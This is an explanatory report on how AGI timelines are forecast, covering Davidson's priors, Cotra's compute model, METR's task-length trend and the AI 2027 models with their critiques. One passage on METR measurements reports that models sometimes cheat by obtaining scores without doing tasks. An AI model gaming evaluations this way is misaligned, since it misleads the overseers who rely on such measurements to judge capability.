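A forecaster who distrusts every estimate of what AGI needs can make a forecast without one. Tom Davidson, who later built a compute model of his own, did this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. According to a review of forecasts by the research institute Epoch AI, Davidson asked what someone should expect if they knew only how long people have been trying to build AI, how much effort they have put in, that they have not succeeded, and how comparable ventures have fared.

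He started from Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* attempts that all failed, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. If each year since the field's founding in 1956 counts as an attempt, there were 64 failures by the end of 2020. The chance of at least one success in the following 16 years is then 16/81, or about 20%.

The rule implies a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is far too high for a project this ambitious. Davidson therefore generalised it. If the chance of success on the first attempt is *p*, the chance on the next attempt after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 1/*p*). With *p* at 1 in 300, the chance of success between 2021 and 2036 falls to 16/379, or about 4%.

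Comparisons with other ventures help to set *p*. The forecast also depends on what counts as an attempt. If an attempt is a researcher-year rather than a calendar year, a growing field makes more attempts each year, which raises the chance of success in the near future. Davidson's overall estimate was 8% by 2036 and about 20% by 2100, which puts the median after the end of the century.

The method requires no guesses about brains or algorithms, but it leaves out most of the evidence. It counts a year in which an AI wins a mathematics competition as one more failure to build AGI, the same as a year without progress. Epoch's staff weighted five models by how much they trusted each, giving *Biological Anchors* an average of 50% and Davidson's priors 28%. The weighted average of all five models had a median of 2089. A similar average of forecasts based on people's overall judgement had a median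 of 2045, so few of those forecasters can have relied only on the number of years already spent trying to build AGI.

### What the later data show

Alexander's 2026 retrospective compares Cotra's assumptions with growth rates that Epoch AI measured and that John Crox collected in 2025. Alexander is also a co-author of *AI 2027*, so he has a stake in shorter timelines. The yearly growth factors are:

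| | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the largest runs | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall. Alexander describes the distance to AGI in Cotra's model as about 12 orders of magnitude. Covering that distance would take about 22 years at the assumed rate and about 12 years at the measured rate.

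Cotra predicted spending on training runs well. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her assumptions with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament's median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, far below her figure of $1 billion for 2025. Alexander considers her estimates of both spending and hardware prices close to correct.

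Her error on algorithms came from generalising from one task. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and that it is slow on easy tasks such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made the simple improvements. The new figure of 3.0 also depends on the choice of task, so it is less certain than the hardware figure.

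The anchors attracted most of the ridicule but had little effect on the result. Alexander reports that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that keeping only a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. He concludes that Nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that an elaborate model can depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it treated the halving times for prices and algorithms as single fixed numbers. Using ranges would have spread out the dates and put more probability on early ones.

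Davidson's 2023 compute model added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch's growth rates into the model, the date became 2030. Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based models now have central estimates in the 2030s. Alexander notes that 2030 fits current opinion, but this is weak confirmation, since the people who hold that opinion have seen the same trends. Part of the apparent error in *Biological Anchors* comes from its milestone, tenfold faster economic growth, which could come years after AGI.

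Cotra had shortened her timelines before most of these measurements. In August 2022 her median was 2040, and readers of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* quote her chances as 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had originally pictured AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, above all scientific research. Her main reason for the change was that she now thought automating most of machine-learning research would be enough, because the resulting systems could help to build the rest. If human researchers would have needed ten more years, AI that made them ten times faster would cut the wait to one year. Machine-learning research also seemed easier to learn from quick feedback, so she gave more weight to the short-horizon hypothesis.

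Other evidence favoured a later date. A 2022 result known as Chinchilla suggested that training data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, rather than to that number raised to the power 0.8. This would raise the computation needed to train a brain-sized model. Companies had also been slower than she expected to turn language models into products.

Readers objected to the shape of Cotra's new forecast, which put the chance of transformative AI arriving at almost 4% a year between 2036 and 2040, and then 1% a year for the next decade. She replied that spending on training was rising quickly from a low base and could not keep doing so. If the boom ended without transformative AI, she argued, the chance in each later year would drop.

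By 2026 she was forecasting nearer milestones. In January, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be almost fully automated that year, and a 5% chance that AI would outperform top human experts across the board. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), on the same blog, that her January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

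### *Situational Awareness* and "AGI by 2027"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, self-published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He also extrapolates effective compute, but measures the distance to AGI from recent AI systems instead of from the brain.

He begins with the four years between GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023), when he thinks OpenAI's models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright secondary-school pupil. He attributes the improvement to growth in effective compute and to "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as training it to follow instructions or giving it tools.

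He then counts growth in orders of magnitude, with computing power adding about half an order a year and better algorithms adding another half. For the four years after GPT-4 he expects between three and six orders, with a best guess of about five, or a factor of 100,000. That is roughly as large as the earlier increase, so he expects a similar jump in ability. He argues that a jump of that size from the level of a bright pupil would produce a system that can do the work of an AI researcher, which he calls "strikingly plausible" by 2027. Further unhobbling would turn the chatbot into something more like a remote colleague.

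The growth rates have held up well. Half an order of magnitude a year from each of the two sources makes a tenfold annual increase, close to the 10.7 in Alexander's comparison. Aschenbrenner's date therefore depends mostly on his claim that another equal increase in effective compute would be enough, which he supports with an analogy to schoolchildren. GPT-4 could pass exams that few pupils could, yet it failed at jobs that a teenager can learn in a week, so it has no clear place on a scale of human ages. Even if it did, equal multiples of computation might not bring equal steps up that scale, and gains from unhobbling have no agreed unit of measurement.

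*Biological Anchors* provides a rough check on Aschenbrenner's forecast. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020. At 10.7-fold growth a year, effective compute, measured relative to 2020 algorithms, would reach about 5 × 10³⁰ by the end of 2027. Cotra's median estimates for a brain-like network range from about 10³¹ with short horizons to 10³⁸ with long ones. Aschenbrenner's forecast therefore relies on the low end of her range, to which she gave a minority of her weight in 2020. Her 2022 argument makes this more reasonable, because AI that does AI research is easier to achieve than AI that transforms the economy.

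Like Cotra, Aschenbrenner thinks the pace cannot last. Once the largest training runs cost a noticeable share of national income, budgets can grow only about as fast as the economy, so he expects AGI either within about a decade or considerably later. Forecasters who reason this way put a lot of probability on the next few years, even if they are very unsure how much computation AGI needs, because effective compute grows by the most orders of magnitude in those years.

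## How is a date extrapolated from the length of tasks AI can do?

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. To get a date, a forecaster plots the time horizons of successive models against their release dates, extends the line, and finds the date when it reaches a chosen task length.

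METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that task length is a useful measure because AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task on their own) often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

### From timed tasks to a trend

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out a shell script from four file names, for example, takes a person three seconds. Fixing the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster takes eight hours. A computer scores every task.

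The researchers paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the time themselves.

Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. The team fitted a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success for a task of any length:

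chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. When a task is as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero, so the model has a 50% chance of success. With a slope in the range METR finds, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed about 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks and 20% of the time on ten-hour tasks.

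The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, plotted by release date. Horizons grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days on average (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single model's horizon, because if the suite contained unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon would be too long but the slope would hardly change.

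The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people take to do the task. AI agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being even on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts new measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

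### Working out a date

The extrapolation itself is one line of arithmetic:

time to target = log₂(target ÷ current horizon) × doubling time

Take as a starting point Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and METR put at about 12 hours. A work-month of 167 hours is 13.9 times as long, which is 3.8 doublings. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away. METR (2026), announcing an enlarged task suite called Time Horizon 1.1, supplied two faster doubling times to set beside the original one:

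| Doubling time | Models it is based on | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | April 2028 | April 2030 |

As in the compute models, the growth rate matters more the further away the target is. The three rates give dates up to 15 months apart for the work-month and up to 29 months apart for the work-year.

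The table starts from the newest model, whereas Kwa and colleagues extended the fitted line. Their central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029. With the same doubling time, the formula gives an earlier date, December 2028, if it starts from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, because o3 was above the line. Opus 4.6 was also above the earlier trend, so the dates in the table assume that its lead over the trend was real and will last.

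The data do not determine which task length corresponds to AGI. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long, and partly because the researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for a task could write large applications, found companies and make scientific discoveries. They caution that their tasks cover only software and research, so a one-month horizon on them is a lower bar than Ngo's. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that readers wrongly took the study as confirmation of AGI within five years, and that the study reveals little about AGI and is evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

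### The suite runs out of hard tasks

The 12-hour starting point is very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, AI would reach tasks one work-month long in November 2027 if we start from the low end, and in July 2026, which has already passed, if we start from the high end.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains why the interval is wide. METR locates a model's horizon between the tasks it can do and the tasks it can't, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

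In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra, who now works at METR, extrapolated it to the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised her median forecast to 24 in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she didn't take that figure literally, because the test suite has few very long tasks and the human completion times for many of those are guesses. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

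In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A work-month is about ten times that limit, and a work-year is 125 times.

Models sometimes cheat by getting the score without doing the task, which makes the newest figures even harder to interpret. METR has people review the runs it suspects. Counting cheating runs as failures gives a shorter horizon than counting them as successes. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR estimated 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. The first and last figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress at the 131-day rate.

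METR's own correction had a much smaller effect. In March 2026 it fixed a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty in the curve fitting that discourages steep slopes. The fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The mistake probably affected the strongest models most, because they fail so few tasks that there is little data to locate their 50% point, and a curve that is too flat reaches 50% at too long a task length. A 20% cut is a third of a doubling, which moves the dates in the table by four to ten weeks. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 already includes the correction.

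The slope has also held as new data were added. Using data to April 2026, Dror Poleg, who charts METR's published results, estimates that task length doubled about every 188 days over all years and every 129 days since 2023.

### The November 2026 update

METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on a revised suite. The suite now includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on a report in The Information, says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a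 work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Astra's release in September 2026, seven months after Opus 4.6, allows a rough check on the table if a work week is 40 hours. Starting from 12 hours in February, a doubling time of 89 days predicts about 62 hours by September, 131 days predicts 36, and 207 days predicts 24. The 131-day doubling time comes closest to 40 hours, though the two measurements come from different suites. Restarting the formula from 40 hours in September, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, gives April 2027 for the work-month and May 2028 for the work-year.

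These dates have a new weakness. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs whose completion times engineers had estimated rather than measured. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on those tasks, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The team suspects that the engineers underestimated the easiest repairs, which would have made weaker models look worse than they were and later improvement look faster. An error that affects all tasks equally changes only the height of the trend line, but one that varies with task length changes its slope and therefore the extrapolated date.

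### Succeeding half the time

Employers would rarely accept a worker who fails half of their assignments. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview ignored this. The model had nearly exhausted METR's tasks only at a 50% success rate, and there was plenty of room left at 80% or 95%.

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than at 50%, so reaching a given length at 80% takes 2 to 2.6 more doublings. If horizons double every 131 days, the projected date for a horizon of one work-month moves from June 2027 to between March and May 2028.

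If the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon and the logistic curve keeps its shape, the 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Requiring 99% success would then add nearly eight doublings, or close to three years at the same rate. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. It expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, because the 80% horizon has doubled every 204 days, almost the same as the 50% horizon.

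If METR is right, requiring more reliability delays every date by a fixed period without changing the growth rate. OpenAI's records of its own work give some reason to doubt this.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with full instructions and can be scored by a computer, while most jobs involve other people, limited resources and goals that change along the way. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are too contrived and the sample of human testers is too small and biased.

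Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection. They rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is novel or the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their performance on the messier half improved at a similar rate to the less messy half, with no sign of a plateau. Even the messiest tasks had an automatic score, though, so the test could not cover the kind of work Witkin has in mind.

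On real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and AI agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. By that measure, a 12-hour horizon covers work that an experienced insider would finish in 40 minutes to 2.4 hours. METR accepts this reading. On its web page, it advises thinking of a task's length as the time a new hire or freelancer would need, and states that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs.

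The best evidence from real work comes from OpenAI, which tracks how often its agents complete research tasks for its staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives these estimated success rates:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve through the two October figures, with each band placed at its midpoint on a log scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes and 13 minutes. The 50% horizon therefore doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon barely changed. These figures are rough because each curve is drawn through only two points, but they suggest that agents at OpenAI are taking on longer work faster than they are becoming reliable.

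In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reaches a harsher conclusion from data published by OpenAI and Google. Faisal reports Naam's estimates of the real-work horizon at 80% success as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the chart.

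If the gap stays at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, it delays any target by about 22 months at the 131-day rate. If real-work horizons also grow more slowly, the delay increases with each remaining doubling, and a date from METR's trend could be wrong by many years.

Part of the gap may come from whose time is counted. OpenAI's 50% horizon of about two hours is roughly 18 times shorter than METR's work week, which matches the largest difference between contractors' and maintainers' times in METR's experiment. Staff also choose which jobs to give agents, and if they choose harder ones as the agents improve, success rates will rise more slowly than ability. Success also depends on the kind of work, as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

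METR has also found exponential growth in other domains, at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude adds 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at the 131-day rate. One of the paper's authors has replied to critics of its methods that the central findings withstand the criticism, as Fox reports in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

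Tasks that need judgement are harder to put on the chart. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own staff score the designs. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been "clearly below" it, but the staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The suite does not yet have enough tasks of this kind to show a trend to extrapolate.

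METR has also tried measuring open-ended work in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget. METR gave six models up to $10,000 a run to speed up a small language model's training, which volunteers had already made very fast. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the best model cut the training time by about 1.5%. METR estimated that each 1% cut costs about $2,500 when humans do the work, a figure it calls very uncertain.

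### Whether the line stays straight

The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that measures of AI ability, unlike thermometers, do not have equal steps. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may be a larger or smaller advance than going from one month to two, so a straight line on METR's chart does not show that ability is growing at a steady rate. Marcus similarly objects to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. A model with a 16-hour horizon in software might still be unable to watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

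Lewis's point weakens claims about the size of each advance more than it weakens forecasts, since a regular trend can be useful even if its units are odd. But it removes any reason to expect the trend to stay regular outside the measured range. Kwa and colleagues write that slower growth in computing power would flatten the trend, while training aimed at long tasks, or AI that does AI research, would probably steepen it. METR has since estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

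An AGI able to do any task that people can would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. This is one argument for superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, and *AI 2027* relies on it. METR compared an exponential curve with a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and found that the exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better.

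### Outside checks

METR posted the paper as a preprint in March 2025, and it appears to have passed peer review for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year. METR had also circulated drafts, and the paper's acknowledgements list 22 readers, including Cotra, Karnofsky and Lifland.

Forecasters now use figures that are newer than the paper. METR released the enlarged suite, the later horizons, the March correction and the November update on its own website. It publishes its analysis code and data, so anyone can refit the curves and test other assumptions. However, it keeps most of the tasks private so that developers cannot train models on them. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's account of how hard the tasks are and how long they would take a person.

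## How did AI 2027 reach its date, and does its model support it?

METR's trend was only weeks old when it became one of the main data sources for the best-known AGI scenario. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. Far more capable AI follows, and whether it kills everyone depends on government policy.

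Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of AI 2027. According to the AI Futures Project, they drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of participants. They published five supporting forecasts with the story. The timelines forecast estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive, and the others cover the pace of progress after that, computing power, the goals AI systems might acquire, and security.

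### The date came before the finished model

According to Kokotajlo, the team set the date of AI 2027 before finishing the supporting forecasts. His own median for AGI at the time was 2027, based on arguments about training AI to act over longer periods and on a crude early version of one of the two methods described below. The team then worked on the story and the forecasts in parallel.

Later modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028. In a comment reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, he wrote that by then it was too late to move the whole story back a year. *AI 2027* describes its scenario as "something like our mode" in the first footnote on its front page.

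Kokotajlo also said that the team would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible. The model was therefore a check on a date the team already had, and the fairest test of it is whether it shows 2027 to be plausible.

### The milestone and the results

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. The definition covers writing the code for experiments, but not deciding which experiments to run. The forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, no large catastrophe and no serious disruption to supply chains.

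Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, then a part-time intern at METR, each chose their own inputs for two methods. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also contributed. The median dates, with 80% ranges, were:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | No forecast |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
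| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The last row adjusts for events outside the models. FutureSearch's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains that its forecasters added about a year because governments might intervene, leading companies might suffer setbacks, and those companies might not make superhuman coders their top priority.

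### Method 1: extending the time horizon

The simpler method extrapolates METR's time horizon at 80% success until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland's inputs were:

| Input | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the start | 15 minutes | None |
| Horizon needed | 10 work-years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
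| Companies' lead over their public models | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

The 15-minute horizon is METR's measurement for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The doubling time is a compromise between METR's long-run figure of about seven months and its figure of 3.5 months for 2024 onwards.

The threshold is largely a judgement. Lifland thought AI able to do six-month jobs at a real company could automate large coding projects. He raised the figure to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and METR timed people who were new to the code. Jurkovic settled on only 1.5 months.

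Both forecasters also had to choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth and 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. He gave the remaining 10% to growth that slows down.

### How a horizon becomes infinite in 45 months

In the superexponential case the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.65. The time needed for *n* doublings is:

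4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, and the total approaches 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The starting horizon does not appear in the formula.

| Doublings | Horizon, starting from 15 minutes | Months if exponential | Months if superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
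| 10 | 256 hours | 45 | 29.3 |
| 16 | 8 work-years | 72 | 36.7 |
| 20 | 131 work-years | 90 | 39.5 |
| 30 | 134,000 work-years | 135 | 43.1 |
| No limit | Infinite | Never | 45 |

The two curves are only four months apart after five doublings, so early data can hardly distinguish them. But the superexponential curve reaches Lifland's threshold of ten work-years in 37 months instead of 73, and Jurkovic's lower threshold in 29 months instead of about 45.

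### The speed-up from AI research

Those figures are months of progress at the 2024 pace. Lifland and Jurkovic also expected AI to help with AI research, which would fit more progress into each calendar month. In Lifland's version, algorithm research starts out 1.1 times as fast as in 2024 and is 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder exists. Algorithms and computing power each account for half of all progress. AI does not speed up the growth of computing power, so the overall pace is the average of the algorithm multiplier and 1, which rises from 1.05 to 4.75 times the 2024 pace.

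Lifland's median inputs, starting in April 2025, give these dates for the superhuman coder:

| | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| No AI speed-up | August 2031 | July 2028 |
| Speed-up as published | July 2028 | December 2026 |
| Speed-up as Lifland intended it | May 2029 | May 2027 |

(The last row corrects a bug described below. All the dates leave out a slowdown in computing power and hiring that the forecasters expected from about 2029.)

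The published forecast comes from a program that draws a random value for each uncertain input, instead of using only the medians, then calculates a date and repeats this thousands of times. With Lifland's inputs, the superhuman coder arrived most often in 2026, and half of the runs reached it by August 2027. This median falls between the two dates in the table that use the published speed-up, because the simulation mixes both curve shapes.

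### Method 2: benchmarks and gaps

The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR had also given to human experts. Lifland and Jurkovic first estimated when AI would match the best human's average score. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
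|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks, up to about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Lifland's medians add up to 42.5 months, Jurkovic's to 32.6 and FutureSearch's to 74.6. The simulated totals tend to be longer, because each estimate has a long tail of high values. They also vary widely, because in the simulation, if one gap takes longer than expected, the others probably do too. The same research speed-up then shortens these times. Without it, Lifland's median would be about four years later.

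Lifland trusts this method more because it estimates each obstacle separately, while method 1 combines them into one very high threshold. The estimates are mostly intuition. For work without tests or detailed instructions, Lifland multiplied three rough ranges, got 0.8 to 45 months, and kept the result because it seemed about right.

*Comments on AI 2027* objects that forecasts of this type have a poor record because people discover new gaps once AI has closed the known ones. A respondent quoted there accepts that people once mistook chess for a test of general intelligence, but argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from AGI. The model allows for unforeseen gaps only in its "anything else" row, where FutureSearch's figure is nearly three times Lifland's.

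### Is the superexponential curve justified?

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, went through the method and the code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The AI Futures Project answered at length that December in its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

titotal's main target was the superexponential curve, for which Lifland and Jurkovic had given four reasons. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, so it counts against the curve, and the team withdrew the argument. Another was METR's faster doubling time since 2024. titotal replied that a jump to a new, faster exponential would look the same, and the team agreed that the recent data were weak evidence.

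The other two reasons are conceptual, and the AI Futures Project has since developed them. One is the argument that growth must eventually become superexponential, because AGI would have an infinite horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic had doubted this argument in a 2025 footnote, because METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it beats people, and even a superhuman AI might fail more often on longer tasks.

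Lifland now thinks this unlikely, and illustrates why with a human programmer sped up 100 times. If the programmer has a 2% chance of completing a very long task in one attempt, the sped-up version could make 100 attempts in the same time, with an 87% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the programmer can recognise a success, which can be difficult when a project takes years.

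Lifland's other argument is that long tasks depend on a common set of skills, such as planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require much new specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires more of those common skills. titotal doubted that this applies to language models, because they learn from examples and short tasks have far more examples and tutorials than long ones. An amateur might manage a week-long job by following tutorials, but a year-long job usually needs years of experience.

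In the discussion that followed, titotal also asked what could cause the later jumps. On the model's median inputs, the horizon grows from 1,000 work-years to 10,000 in about five weeks, even before counting any speed-up from AI research. Computing power, data and staff would hardly change in that time.

The infinite-horizon argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish when growth should become superexponential. Excluding the slowing scenario, half of the original simulation's growth scenarios became superexponential immediately, at a horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland's intuition is that the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. When he compared the difficulty of different doublings without looking at what his answers implied, he got a reduction of about 7% per doubling between hours and weeks, and 30% between weeks and years. By his estimate, the 10% formula speeds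 growth up too much at short horizons and too little at long ones. He nevertheless says that the team should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

### Starting values and missing uncertainty

A Reddit user changed the model's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. According to titotal, the most likely date for the superhuman coder stayed in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The change adds about 36 doublings, which take more than 13 years at the 2024 pace in the exponential case. In the superexponential case they add only eight months, because all the doublings must still happen within 45 months.

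The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would be much further back on the same curve, so its first doubling would take about 16 years. This answers the nanosecond test, which describes a world with very different data. But it also means the starting horizon and the doubling time have to be estimated together, and the original program let users change one without the other.

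titotal also objected that two inputs had no range at all. The starting horizon was exactly 15 minutes in every run, and each superexponential doubling was exactly 10% shorter. The first omission matters little, because being wrong by a factor of two costs one doubling, or about 4.5 months. The 10% matters much more. On Lifland's other median inputs, reaching ten work-years takes 51 months if each doubling is 5% shorter, 37 months at 10%, and 28 months at 15%, all before the speed-up.

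However, when Lifland used a range for the percentage in a May 2025 update, his median moved by only one month. Values above and below 10% roughly cancel out in the median, so leaving out the range mainly made the forecast look more certain than it was.

### Errors that moved the date

titotal found the most consequential mistake by running the speed-up formula backwards. It gave a research pace for 2022 of about 0.6, although a pace of 1 was supposed to mean no help from AI. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster.

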